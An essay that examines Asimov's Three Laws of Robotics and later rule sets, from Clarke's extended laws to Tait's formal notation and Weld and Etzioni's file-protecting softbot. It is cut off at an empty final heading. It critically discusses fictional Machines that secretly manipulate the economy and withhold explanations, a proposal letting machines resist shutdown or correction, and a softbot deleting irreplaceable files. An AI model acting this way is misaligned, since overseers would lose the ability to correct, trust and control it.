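# Rules for robots and machines beyond Asimov's Three Laws

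## What Asimov's Three Laws were written to govern

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules of behaviour for fictional robots. The American writer Isaac Asimov first published all three together in a 1942 short story, and discussions of how autonomous machines should act still often start from them. They require a robot to avoid harming people, obey people's orders, and preserve itself, with earlier duties outranking later ones. The laws cover how a machine should treat people. A robot could follow all three as well as it was able and still do its work badly one day in five, take orders from an intruder, or break down without alerting anyone.

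Others have since tried to fill those gaps. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the information-systems consultant Roger Clarke tested the laws against the problems of real machines, and he then drafted a longer set. In 2024, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published laws that deal with reliability. Companies now write rules in ordinary language for robots that run on AI models, and safety standards and European law put duties on manufacturers. What each of these adds depends on what Asimov's laws already covered, which was less than their fame suggests.

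### The text and its origin

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has an engineer on Mercury count the laws off on his gloved fingers. Slightly shortened, they run:

1. A robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction", let one come to harm.
2. It must obey "the orders given it by human beings", unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It must "protect its own existence", provided that doing so breaks neither the First Law nor the Second.

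The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* (2021) dates the First Law on its own to the story "Liar!" of May 1941, and all three laws to "Runaround", published in the magazine *Astounding* in March 1942. Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell Jr, with formulating them in a conversation in December 1940, but Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's earlier robot stories.

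Asimov wanted to get away from the plot in which somebody makes a robot and the robot destroys its maker. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) traces it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which gave English the word "robot" and in which manufactured workers rebel and wipe out mankind. By the 1930s the science-fiction magazines were running this story over and over. Asimov found it dull and thought it bad engineering. Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, quotes him as saying, "My robots were machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers." Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, electric wiring has insulation and pressure cookers have safety valves. Asimov reasoned that robots were artefacts too, so their designers would surely build in safeguards, perhaps imperfect but as good as they could make them.

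The First Law therefore started out as a kind of safety feature, like the insulation on a wire. But the laws were also meant to supply plots, and Asimov said openly that they contained just enough ambiguity to keep the stories coming. This makes the stories a selective test of the laws, because they mostly show failures that make a good puzzle, with a cause that two clever men can work out by talking. They are rarely about ordinary faults such as a worn bearing or a flat battery.

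### Speedy at the selenium pool

The Second and Third Laws each make an exception for conflicts with the laws above them. Read literally, these exceptions rank the laws strictly, so a robot must obey even a trivial order at any risk to itself, unless obeying would cause or allow harm to a person.

Asimov's robots have "positronic" brains, and each law sets up what he calls a potential in the brain, a push towards or away from some action. Gregory Powell, the engineer in "Runaround", gives the example of a robot walking into danger. The Third Law sets up a potential that turns the robot back. If somebody has ordered it to go on, the Second Law sets up a higher potential in the opposite direction, and the robot goes on. The laws keep their ranking because a higher law normally sets up a larger potential, but the sizes can vary with the tone of the order, the nearness of the danger, and how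 the manufacturer has tuned the model.

All three laws go wrong at once in the story. Powell and his partner Mike Donovan have come to reopen a mining station on the sunlit side of Mercury. The photo-cell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and repairs need a kilogram of selenium. Donovan sends their one modern robot, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to the nearest selenium pool, seventeen miles away. The errand seems routine, so he tells Speedy to go and get some selenium without conveying any urgency. Five hours later Speedy has not come back.

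The men eventually work out the cause. Volcanic gas seeping up near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes a robot's body by combining with its iron to form a volatile compound. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so his makers strengthened his Third Law. The casual order pulls him weakly towards the pool, while the danger pushes him away with unusual force. He circles at the distance where the two are equal.

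A small model makes the balance easier to see. It is an illustration and does not come from Asimov. Let the order pull the robot inwards with a strength *c* that is the same at every distance. Let the danger push it outwards with a strength *k*/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the pool in metres and *k* combines how hazardous the place is with how strongly the robot shrinks from hazards. The two are equal when

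*c* = *k*/*r*, which gives *r* = *k*/*c*.

With *k* = 100, a casual order of strength 2 leaves the robot 50 metres from the pool, and a firm order of strength 10 brings it to 10 metres. The danger drives the robot back out if it strays inside the balancing distance, and the order draws it back in if it strays outside. The equation fixes only the distance, not the direction, so the robot can balance at any point on a ring around the pool, and one that cannot settle can wander along the ring forever. Speedy completed four circuits in the two hours Donovan tracked him.

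In the model, a stronger order shrinks the ring but never closes it, because no finite *c* brings *r* down to zero. The Third Law as written would not produce a ring. If obedience strictly outranked self-protection, Speedy would have walked into the gas at once, fetched the selenium, and accepted any corrosion. The deadlock exists because weights replaced the strict ranking, and because the manufacturer then changed one of the weights to protect a costly product.

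The men cannot fix the problem with a firmer order, because the conflict has scrambled about half of Speedy's brain. He thinks they are playing a game and answers with scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan. Their first remedy, proposed by Donovan, is to increase the danger. They have two older robots hurl jars of oxalic acid to the ground behind Speedy, where the heat breaks the acid down into carbon dioxide, water and more carbon monoxide. Speedy runs from it towards the men, slows, and drifts back to his circuit. In the model, this doubles *k* to 200 and pushes the ring out to 100 metres, but the ring returns to 50 when the gas disperses. Powell sees that they can move the point of balance as often as they like without getting rid of it.

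Powell finally breaks Speedy's loop by using the First Law. He rides out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes, dismounts, and walks until he is too far out to get back by himself. Then he calls to Speedy that he is dying. The old robot he rode out on responds first. Its makers, anxious to reassure the public, had built that generation to move only with a human rider on its shoulders, but it sets off towards him alone and ignores his order to stop. Its response follows the ranking of the Laws as written, since a threat to a person overrides both a standing restriction and a direct order. A moment later Speedy leaves his loop, seizes Powell and carries him to the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he returns in a little over 42 minutes.

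The rescue is weak evidence that such laws would save anyone. Donovan asks whether the First Law will still operate in a robot as deranged as Speedy, and Powell can only reply that he will have to chance it. The law does operate, because Asimov wrote the story that way. In a real machine, a fault that disables the planning software may well also disable a safety check that runs on the same computer.

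The story has another gap that its characters never mention. No law required Speedy to report that he had failed, to give up after a certain number of fruitless circuits, or to come back within radio range and explain. Radio on that side of Mercury does not carry beyond two miles, so Donovan had to track a stray short-wave signal from Speedy's body, which revealed only his position, and plot the results on a map. Donovan could have ordered Speedy to report back, since the Second Law covers any instruction, but he did not think of it. The First Law's clause about harm "through inaction" did not help either, because a robot can act only on harm it knows about. The two men would die without the selenium, but Donovan's order gave no hint of that.

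### The Zeroth Law

The First Law protects each individual "human being". "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), explores what happens when machines must look after the whole species. Four giant calculating Machines direct the world's economy, and small errors have begun to appear. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is short of its target. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that a group of industrialists opposed to the Machines is committing sabotage by ignoring their instructions.

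Susan Calvin, the leading expert on robot behaviour, gives him a different explanation. The Machines work for everyone, so their First Law replaces "a human being" with "humanity". Economic collapse would harm humanity most, and the destruction of the Machines is its most likely cause. The Machines have therefore been arranging small losses that push their opponents out of positions of influence.

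That one substitution changes how all the Laws work. Self-preservation, which came last in 1942, now comes first, as a means of protecting mankind. A Machine may harm particular people if the harm is slight and spares a greater number, and one factory owner loses his factory as a result. Ignoring a Machine's advice no longer achieves anything, because a Machine that expects an executive to depart from its advice biases the advice in advance to compensate. The Machines also stop being candid. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine about the surplus steel, it replies that "The matter admits of no explanation", and Calvin thinks it is refusing to explain because people would be unhappier if they knew.

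Anyone who has to maintain such a system also cannot tell its mistakes from its deliberate acts. Byerley began his inquiry because he thought the Machines were making mistakes. A Machine might have caused a surplus of twenty thousand tons of steel through a miscalculation or on purpose, for the good of mankind, and Byerley cannot find out which. Calvin admits that her explanation is a guess.

Asimov made the idea a formal law in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). As Clarke reports it, the law says that a robot "may not injure humanity" or let humanity come to harm by failing to act. It is called the Zeroth Law because it outranks the First, and each of the older laws now has an exception for it. A robot may injure a person, or let someone come to harm, if obeying the First Law would violate the Zeroth.

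The best objection to the Zeroth Law appears in the novel itself. A human roboticist says that one can point to a person and see the injury, but nobody can point to humanity because it is an abstraction. A robot answers that it might detect the hum of the entire population's mental activity, but no engineer knows how to give a robot that ability. Another passage describes the First Law as dealing with individuals and certainties, and the Zeroth Law as dealing with vague groups and probabilities. This overstates the difference a little, since harm to one person is often a matter of probability too, but the difference is still large. After an accident, investigators can usually establish whether a robot hurt someone. They would have no comparable way to establish that a robot had harmed humanity, or that it had been right to hurt someone for humanity's sake. Because nobody else could check,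 the robot would be the only judge of whether it had obeyed the law.

### The laws as a description of any good tool

Late in his career, Asimov played down the foresight that admirers saw in the laws. In *Guest Commentary* (1981), a one-page column for the home-computer magazine *Compute!*, he argues that the laws were obvious from the start and apply to every tool people use. His example is a knife, which must first be safe to use, so it has a handle. It must then be effective, so it has a sharp edge, provided the edge does not make it unsafe. Finally, it must last, so its maker chooses a tough material that neither dulls nor snaps, provided this does not make the knife less safe or effective.

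The comparison is persuasive, but it changes the laws more than Asimov acknowledges. It replaces obedience with effectiveness, although a robot can obey without being effective. After five hours, an order was still pulling Speedy towards the pool, and he had delivered no selenium. The comparison also replaces self-protection with durability, which comes from the cutler's choice of steel rather than anything the knife does. Both changes move the duty from the machine to its maker. The 1942 laws are instructions for a robot to follow, while the knife version is a rule for the person who designs the knife.

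Asimov also applies the pattern to the Constitution of the United States (safe against tyranny, responsive to the people's needs, durable through amendment) and even to a person's diet and job. An order of priorities that fits both a knife and a constitution is probably sensible, but it contains no quantities and cannot settle many questions about either. Knowing that a knife should be effective and durable doesn't help a buyer work out how many cuts it will make before it dulls, or how often blades of that type snap. Asimov had no doubts about the principle. When people asked whether his laws would really govern robots, he answered that they were "the only way in which rational human beings can deal with robots", and added, sadly, that human beings are not always rational.

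### Reliability, safety, security and fail-safe design

Engineers distinguish several properties that people lump together when they call a tool "good". A robot lawnmower, which crosses a garden by itself with a spinning blade underneath, needs all four properties below. The figures are invented.

| Property | Meaning | In a robot lawnmower |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How often, or for how long, a machine does its task correctly under stated conditions | It finishes the lawn on 98 dry days out of 100 |
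| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whether or not the machine does its task | It does not cut a child's foot or fling stones at passers-by |
| Security | Protection against people who deliberately try to misuse, alter or take over the machine | A stranger in the street cannot start it from a phone |
| Fail-safe design | Design such that a fault leaves the machine in a state that does no harm, usually stopped | If the sensor that detects lifting breaks, the blade stops |

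A mower can have any one of these properties without the others. With a dead battery, it is safe in the shed but unreliable. Without a guard around the blade, it may cut grass well for ten years and be dangerous the whole time. A strong password keeps strangers out but doesn't protect the owner from the blade. Sometimes the properties conflict. For example, a mower that halts at every odd sensor reading will leave more lawns half cut. A mower that loses power on a steep bank may roll, so its brake has to engage when the current fails.

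Of the four, the First Law deals directly with safety, but in absolute terms that no engineer would accept. Every mower carries some risk of injury, and a designer's task is to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. If no risk were allowed, a mower could hardly be used. The clause about inaction is even more demanding, since it would require the mower to leave the lawn to help a neighbour who was about to fall off a ladder.

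The laws cover reliability only indirectly. The Second Law requires a robot to carry out orders, which presupposes that it can. The Third Law gives it a reason to avoid damage, which should help it last, but at the selenium pool that law stopped the work. The laws also do not mention the conditions a robot was built for. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", a story Asimov collected in 1964, a robot designed for the Moon turns up in the Virginia woods, and a mathematician at its manufacturer warns that no one can predict how it will react.

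The Second Law undermines security because it requires robots to obey "human beings" without specifying which ones. If a thief tells the mower to drive up a ramp into his van, the First Law does not apply because no person comes to harm. The Third Law might give the mower a reason to refuse, but orders override it. The old robots on Mercury insist on a rider, but they likewise address whoever speaks to them as "Master". Asimov also relies on the laws staying as the factory installed them, though his own fiction gives reason to doubt that they will. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, "Little Lost Robot" (1947) features robots whose First Law lacks the inaction clause.

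The Three Laws include no fail-safe. They describe how a working robot chooses between actions, but specify no state for it to enter when it can no longer choose. When this happened to Speedy, he kept running, corroded, developed a limp, and told nobody. Switching off, the usual fail-safe, would not have saved the men either, because they needed selenium and a motionless robot could not bring it back. They needed a robot that would turn back while there was still time and report that it could not get through. They might then have tried another pool, since a survey had marked three before they sent Speedy out and he had tried only the nearest.

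## Roger Clarke's test of the laws and his longer set

Clarke read Asimov's robot stories as engineering thought experiments in an article that the magazine *Computer* ran in two parts, in December 1993 and January 1994. Asimov had specified a way of controlling machines and then tested it in fiction for some 45 years. His robots get into trouble in almost every story, and Clarke treated that trouble as evidence of whether the laws could control real robots. He concluded that the stories discredit the laws for that purpose.

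### Words, ignorance and judgement

Some of the failures come from single words. In "Risk" (1955), a robot has orders to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". It is much stronger than the person who chose that word, so it bends the bar and ruins a hyperspace experiment. The word "harm" causes worse trouble in "Liar!", where a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as injury and so tells people what they want to hear. The term "human being" is open to abuse, because the First Law protects only those who fit the definition a robot's designers gave it. Clarke points out that a definition could depend on skin colour, height or accent. *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (Singer, 2009) cites a story in which robots recognise only one group as human and carry out genocide without breaking any law.

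A robot can also do harm because it does not know enough. In one of Clarke's cases, a murderer has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it. ETHW's *Asimov's Ethics of Robot Behavior*, a page on an engineering-history wiki, adds that the first robot has been told someone will throw the milk away, which is why it complies. A character in *The Naked Sun* (1957) complains that the First Law really forbids only what the robot knows would injure a person. Clarke also describes a robot without first-aid training that moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spinal cord. Training would fix that problem, but the milk case is harder because each robot knows only half of the facts and no law requires either of them to ask questions.

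Even a well-informed robot must use judgement. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches a small girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down, and knocks the breath out of her. Read strictly, the First Law forbids this. Robbie has to decide that winding the girl is better than letting the tractor crush her, which is easy, but other comparisons are harder. One action might carry a 90 per cent chance of bruising one person, and the alternative a 1 per cent chance of killing another. The robot needs a scale for weighing bruises against deaths, and the laws do not provide one. Asimov's characters give inconsistent advice. One says that a robot may not judge whether anybody deserves to die. Another says that robots consider only the number of people, because weighing their talents or usefulness would take too long for the robot to act.

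### Deadlock, and orders from several people

Speedy's circuit around the selenium pool is Clarke's first example of deadlock. The later novels call this condition "roblock", and it can result from two contradictory orders of equal force. Asimov eventually solves the problem by having the robot pick one option unpredictably and stick to it. But Clarke lists the power to make arbitrary decisions among the reasons people may hand control to a robot and be unable to get it back.

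The alternative is to rank the people who give the orders. "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) asks whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent person who does not understand the order's consequences. Two robots conclude that they should obey whoever is fittest by mind, character and knowledge. They then disregard bodily form, and one recognises the other as the fittest human available. Clarke observes that the laws themselves give an owner no more authority than anyone else, so a second person can countermand the first person's orders.

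An order to wait raises a stranger problem. In "Robot Dreams", a robot receives an order not to move, speak or hear until someone says its name again. Clarke asks how the robot can hear its name if it is not hearing anything. He also asks whether the First Law still operates while the robot waits, which Asimov does not seem to have explored. If the law does not operate, an intruder can disable a robot security guard by telling it to wait.

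### The extended set

Clarke argued that the published laws do not fully explain how Asimov's robots behave, and that the stories rely on further laws that nobody in them states. He wrote these out and combined them with the 1985 version of the laws, which includes the Zeroth Law. His set, with the repeated exceptions trimmed, is:

- Meta-Law: A robot "may not act unless its actions are subject to" these Laws.
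- Law Zero: It may not injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm.
- Law One: It may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm, unless this would violate "a higher-order Law".
- Law Two: (a) It must obey orders from human beings. (b) It must obey "the orders given it by superordinate robots", meaning robots set over it.
- Law Three: (a) It must "protect the existence of a superordinate robot". (b) It must protect its own existence.
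- Law Four: It must "perform the duties for which it has been programmed".
- Procreation Law: It may not help to design or build another robot that the Laws would not govern.

Laws Two, Three and Four give way to any law above them, and within Laws Two and Three, part (a) takes priority over part (b).

The Meta-Law deals with robots in which the laws have stopped working. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot would become completely inoperable long before the First Law could fail. Clarke replied that this would require the robot to have an additional controller that watched for possible breaches and then reported the problem or immobilised the robot.

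The Procreation Law stops robots from building robots that are not subject to the laws. "Little Lost Robot" shows why even a small change to the laws matters, through robots whose First Law lacks the clause against allowing harm by inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then be free to let it fall. The Procreation Law would not have prevented this change, because people ordered it and the law binds only robots. Clarke accepted that human manufacturers would need a separate legal ban.

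Part (b) of Law Two and part (a) of Law Three are for robots that work in groups. Under Asimov's laws, a robot foreman has authority only if a human tells each robot in the team to obey it, and the scope of that order may be unclear. Clarke's version makes the foreman's authority permanent and requires the other robots to protect it, even if doing so destroys them. The extended set sets up a chain of command among robots but does not rank the people who give orders, so a stranger's order still counts for as much as the owner's.

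### The duty to perform

Law Four is closer to a rule about reliability than anything in Asimov. Clarke added it because the original laws give a robot no reason to work unless somebody has told it to, and constantly instructing a robot would be tiresome.

A hypothetical hospital robot carries blood samples from the wards to the laboratory at night. At two in the morning it stops in an empty corridor, and nobody finds it until six. If it stopped because its motor was overheating, it has obeyed Clarke's laws, since self-protection (Law Three) outranks duty (Law Four). If a wheel has jammed, the robot is failing in its duty, but Law Four doesn't specify what it should do instead. If its software has frozen, it is not applying any of the laws. As with Speedy, no law requires the robot to raise the alarm unless it knows that someone will come to harm.

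The controller behind the Meta-Law would help only a little, because Clarke described it as either reporting the problem or immobilising the robot, and the robot in the corridor is already immobile. Law Four also sets no numerical standard, so it does not distinguish between a robot that delivers 98 samples out of 100 and one that delivers 60, though both fall short of it.

Clarke came much closer to filling this gap in a 2014 paper on drones. By then he was proposing requirements for designers. A drone should detect faults in its equipment and communications and fall back on actions planned in advance to minimise harm. It should also recognise when it has reached the limits of what it can handle and return control to a person. Simply stopping is not an adequate fallback, because an aircraft in flight has no state of rest. He admitted that engineers find terms such as "fail-safe" hard to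 define operationally and hard to implement.

In the same paper, Clarke says that the Three Laws, and the additional laws he had found in the stories, appeared to have had "little or no effect" on robot design, professional codes or regulation anywhere. *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Hedlund and Persson, 2024) describes two episodes that mostly support his view. In 2007 the South Korean government drew up a robot ethics charter that was supposed to reflect the laws, but the 2018 revision does not mention them. In 2016 the European Parliament suggested the laws as guiding principles for robots, was harshly criticized, and did not repeat the suggestion in its later work on AI ethics.

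Clarke wrote that the stories, taken together, disprove Asimov's starting point, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. In *Asimov for Lawmakers*, De Cooman and Petit (2023) likewise say that the stories describe the laws failing. Clarke's first claim is sound. One fictional glass of poisoned milk is enough to show that the First Law, as written, permits a murder. But the stories don't establish his second claim, because they test only rules built on words like "harm". A rule that a mower's blade must stop when the mower leaves the ground constrains a machine quite well, because a cheap sensor can tell whether the condition holds.

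### Singer's objections

Clarke took the laws seriously enough to extend them, but Singer, a strategist writing for the Brookings Institution, thought they were the wrong place to start and argued that nobody could build them into a machine. He quoted Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot is named after Asimov's book, as saying that he could not do it. He also quoted the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who complained that the laws are in English and asked how anyone was supposed to program that.

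That objection was strong in 2009 but is much weaker now. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a robot planner that used Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics, "despite their obvious shortcomings". When a person seemed to be heading towards a dangerous spot, the planner suggested points where the robot could step in, and the software compared each pair of options under each law. Under the First Law, for instance, it ranked higher whichever option kept the person further from danger. AI language models don't need the laws translated into code. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes the Three Laws, in plain English, among its hand-written rule sets for robots. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) has a model check answers against the laws, including the Zeroth, and label each one "ethical", "neutral" or "non-ethical".

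So a machine can now consult the laws, but that doesn't mean it can apply them correctly. On that question, Clarke's findings hold up better than Singer's. The planner worked in a setting where objects could be defined in advance as safe or dangerous, which removes the hardest part of deciding what counts as harm.

Singer's second argument was that the armed forces, which paid for much of robotics research, wanted the reverse of all three laws: robots that can kill, that won't take orders from just anyone, and that don't care about their own survival. His point about killing shows that some buyers will reject the First Law, but it is no reason to leave the law out of a kitchen robot. His point about orders applies far more widely. He did not want Osama bin Laden to be able to command his robot, and a hospital or a homeowner has the same worry about thieves. His point about survival is weak,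 because the Second Law already makes Asimov's robots obey orders that will destroy them, provided no person comes to harm.

He also thought that talk of moral machines distracts from the people behind them. He asked what code of ethics a young roboticist could turn to, who should be allowed to own a surveillance drone, and what engineers should refuse to build. Clarke came to a similar view. In *Guidelines for the Responsible Business Use of AI* (2018), he says that there is no means of programming values into artefacts, and he assigns responsibility at each stage to researchers, engineers, developers, sellers and users.

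The laws can still be useful, though. Hedlund and Persson reword each one as a responsibility of AI developers and test the result on an algorithm that recommends content online. They soon run into the old flaw in the Second Law, which would require the algorithm to obey hackers, so they change "humans" to "authorised humans".

### The right to take a risk

Singer's examples come from war, but a 2017 essay in The Conversation describes a different fault, using robots that care for older people. Falls are a common hazard after 65. A person of that age may reasonably prefer living with the after-effects of a fall to living under constant watch, and may want to go for a steep walk. A robot that respects this decision breaks the First Law's clause about inaction. Ordering the robot not to intervene does not help, because the First Law overrides orders. The clause therefore works against any robot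 meant to keep its owner independent.

This objection is hard to answer within the laws as Asimov wrote them. Removing the clause would avoid it, and according to ETHW, the novelist Roger MacBride Allen did so in his own version of the laws. But that would bring back the problem of the falling weight in "Little Lost Robot", and it would also allow a care robot to watch its owner choke without helping.

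The essay's own solution is for the robot to respect a competent adult's decision as long as only minor injury results, and to protect the adult's privacy by not telling the family about the plan. But nobody knows before the walk whether a fall will cause a bruise or a broken hip, so the robot would have to act on a prediction, and someone would have to tell it how much risk is acceptable. It would also have to judge whether its owner was competent, which can be hard even for doctors.

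### Rules against impersonation

Other writers have added laws to fill gaps they saw in Asimov's. The Bulgarian novelist Lyuben Dilov wrote a Fourth Law in 1974: "A robot must establish its identity as a robot in all cases." In his novel, the law ends designers' expensive practice of making robots as humanlike as possible. Another Bulgarian writer, Nikola Kesarovski, later added a fifth law, that a robot must know it is a robot. In his story, a humanlike robot that does not know this kills someone by hugging them.

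Dilov's idea has become more practical now that software can hold a convincing conversation. In 2025 Dariusz Jemielniak proposed a fourth law in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, under which a robot or AI must not deceive people by impersonating a human being. This rule is less demanding than Dilov's, which would require even a welding arm that nobody could mistake for a person to announce that it is a robot.

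The rule fills a gap in the Three Laws. In "Evidence" (1946), a humanlike robot stands for public office, and his opponent cannot expose him by his behaviour, because a robot that keeps the Three Laws acts much like a very good man. The rule is also easier to check than most rules of conduct, since an inspector can ask a machine what it is and record the answer. But it is still a rule of conduct, and a delivery robot that always identifies itself honestly can still lose one parcel in five.

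### The laws in formal notation

Tait (2025), in *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, goes back to the original three laws and blames their failures on vague wording. He proposes defining the terms and then restating everything in mathematics, which he says will leave no ambiguity or loopholes.

His First Law requires an AI to choose an action that keeps the expected physical and psychological damage to each identifiable person below a set threshold. Valid consent lifts the limit, which would allow surgery and, presumably, the steep walk. If no available action keeps everyone below the threshold, the AI must minimise the total damage. His Second Law requires obedience only within the machine's "declared operational domain", so a nursing robot would not have to obey an order to mow a distant lawn. It also ranks requests by the authority of the person making them, which Clarke's set does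 not. His Third Law requires the AI to maximise its own expected working life, subject to the other two.

The formal version turns harm into a number. For an action *a* and a person *h*, the expected damage is

*d*(*a*, *h*) = E[ ∫ *e*^(−λ*t*) *r*(*t*) d*t* ], with *t* running from 0 to *T*.

Here *r*(*t*) is the rate at which the action damages the person at time *t*, E is the average over possible outcomes, λ is the rate at which future damage loses weight, and *T* is how far ahead the AI looks. If λ is 0.1 per year, the threshold is 10, and *T* is 30 years, a harm of size 100 that is sure to happen stays above the threshold up to about 23 years ahead, compared with about 7 years for a harm of size 20. The AI therefore has to look further ahead for grave harms than for slight ones, but it never has to trace an action's consequences for a billion years.

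This is a real improvement on "harm", and so is the idea that an auditor could calculate whether a machine had complied. The trouble starts when one runs the formulas. Tait's own example is a robot that finds two cars sinking in a river and can reach only one. Put one person in each car, keep the threshold at 10, and use these invented figures:

| Action | Damage to Ann | Damage to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
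| Rescue Ann | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Rescue Ben | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 200 |

No action keeps both people below 10, so the law in words requires the robot to minimise the total, which it can do by rescuing either one. In such emergencies, however, the formula allows only actions that leave *every* person at or above the threshold. Rescuing Ann leaves her at 1, so that option is excluded, as is rescuing Ben, and the robot can only do nothing. If a third person is standing safely on the bank, no action qualifies and the formula gives no instruction. Extending the formula to all available actions would fix this, but as written it is less safe than the law in words.

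The treatment of consent has a similar flaw. Suppose Ben shouts that the robot should leave him, and this counts as valid consent both to rescuing Ann and to doing nothing. The formula lets the robot choose any action to which *at least one* person has consented, so it may leave Ann to drown although she never agreed to that. If nobody has given the robot a binding order, then under Tait's combined policy it chooses whichever of those actions best prolongs its working life, which probably means staying out of the river.

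The text and the formula also differ in smaller ways. When two people of equal authority make requests, the text gives priority to the more efficient task, while the formula gives it to the earlier request. The text also lets each jurisdiction decide how to rank harms when someone must suffer, but the formula ranks them by the worst individual harm, then by the total.

The wording of Tait's First Law does not guarantee the protection he describes. He says it would stop a medical robot from killing a patient to harvest organs. But if five others will die without transplants and no other treatment exists, no action keeps all six people below the threshold. The clause about minimising total damage then applies, and one death is less damage than five. A jurisdiction could choose a ranking that forbids the killing, but then the local law would be what protects the patient.

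Tait's rules still require as inputs much of what made Asimov's laws difficult. Legal authorities must set the threshold and the time horizon, and somebody must verify that a person is competent to consent. The robot must be able to predict the damage each available action would do to every identifiable person, and measure grief and broken legs on the same scale. The robot in the poisoned milk example would hand over the glass because it would calculate an expected damage near zero. Tait also allows a machine to resist being shut down or modified if the intervention would predictably increase harm, so a machine whose predictions were wrong could resist people trying to correct them.

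Tait's laws set weaker reliability requirements than Clarke's. They include a measure of how long a machine stays operable, but they don't require it to work without a request. A robot without orders would do best on that measure by staying still to reduce wear on its bearings. Under Tait's laws, the hospital robot that stopped in the corridor would still have no duty to tell anyone.

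## First Laws for software: protecting files and work

Tait's robot must measure grief and broken legs on the same scale before it can act. A program that manages files has an easier task, because it can check directly whether a file exists and whether there is another copy. Two proposals adapt the First Law to ordinary computers by replacing bodily injury with lost files and lost work. One, from AI research in 1994, gives a program conditions to check before each action. The other, from a 2000 book on interface design, is that designers should build computers that don't lose people's work.

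### An order to clear the disk

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a "softbot", a software robot that carries out orders on a computer. Its user tells it to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

The softbot has carried out its order correctly. A planning program like this searches for a sequence of actions that achieves its goal, and stops when it finds one. The goal here specifies only how full the disk should be, so the program treats deleting a thesis and deleting old log files as equally good. A construction robot in the same paper fills a pothole as ordered, then leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

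Weld and Etzioni considered several remedies before choosing their own. A designer could score every possible outcome, but the program would then have to find the best plan instead of an acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. The program could try to prove each action harmless before taking it, but this was far too slow. Engineers could build simple reactive agents with safe habits, but they would have to repeat the work for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni settled on a weaker remedy that took less work, a list of conditions that the planner must respect.

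They defined two kinds of constraint. The first, *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent to make a condition false at any point. If *C*(*f*) is a condition on a file *f*, then

if *C*(*f*) is true at the start, it must be true after every action in the plan.

The second, *restore*, applies only at the end:

if *C*(*f*) is true at the start, it must be true after the last action, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

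A dont-disturb constraint outranks the user's order, as the First Law outranks the Second, but a restore constraint ranks below the order. This assumes that users would rather have a task done untidily than not at all.

Both constraints compare the world with how it was when the agent received its order. If a user wants her files kept private and one of them is already public, the agent need not make it private, but it must not expose any others. Doing nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no set of them can trap an agent in the kind of deadlock that held Speedy at the selenium pool. Weld and Etzioni left Asimov's clause about inaction, under which doing nothing can be a violation, out of their two constraints.

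### Four ways to free fifty megabytes

The following figures are invented. A disk holds 1,000 megabytes and is 95 per cent full, so the softbot must free more than 50. It can choose among three items: a thesis (60 megabytes, no copy on tape), some old logs (60 megabytes, already on tape), and a set of measurements (120 megabytes, no copy on tape, which would compress to 50). The user has set one constraint of each kind:

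- Dont-disturb: every file is on tape or still on the disk.
- Restore: no file that began uncompressed ends up compressed.

| Plan | Disk use afterwards | Dont-disturb | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the thesis | 89% | Broken | Kept |
| Copy the thesis to tape, then delete it | 89% | Kept | Kept |
| Delete the logs | 89% | Kept | Kept |
| Compress the measurements | 88% | Kept | Broken |

With only the goal to go by, the softbot could pick any of the four. Suppose it first considers deleting the thesis. The planner compares each effect of the delete command with each dont-disturb constraint, and it finds that the thesis would no longer be on the disk, which breaks the constraint unless a tape copy exists. It then has four possible responses:

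1. *Disavow* the threat, if the effect was already true at the start. The thesis was on the disk, so this fails.
2. *Confront* it, if the command has that effect only in some circumstances, by making sure those circumstances do not arise. A delete command always deletes, so this fails too.
3. *Evade* it by making the other half of the condition true. The softbot copies the thesis to tape first, which gives the second plan.
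4. *Refuse* the action and look for another, which may lead to the logs.

If the machine had no tape drive and nothing else to remove, the softbot would have to turn the order down.

The planner handles restore constraints later, once it has a safe plan. Suppose it has chosen to compress the measurements. Uncompressing them to clean up would fill the disk to 95 per cent again and undo the goal, so the planner leaves them compressed. Deleting the logs would have left nothing to clean up, but the planner had fixed its method before it handled the restore constraints. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this flaw. They could have let the planner go back and change its method, but it might then have had to search through every way of reaching the goal. They had not met the problem in practice, partly because most software actions have an inverse. For example, an agent that uncompresses an old mail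 file to search it can compress it again.

The check takes little computation. Its running time grows with the number of effects an action has times the number of elementary conditions in the constraints, so an action with 5 effects checked against 40 conditions needs about 200 comparisons. The effect on the search for a plan is harder to predict. Ruling out actions sometimes shortens the search, but sometimes the planner has to search much deeper and may never finish.

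### What nobody put on the list

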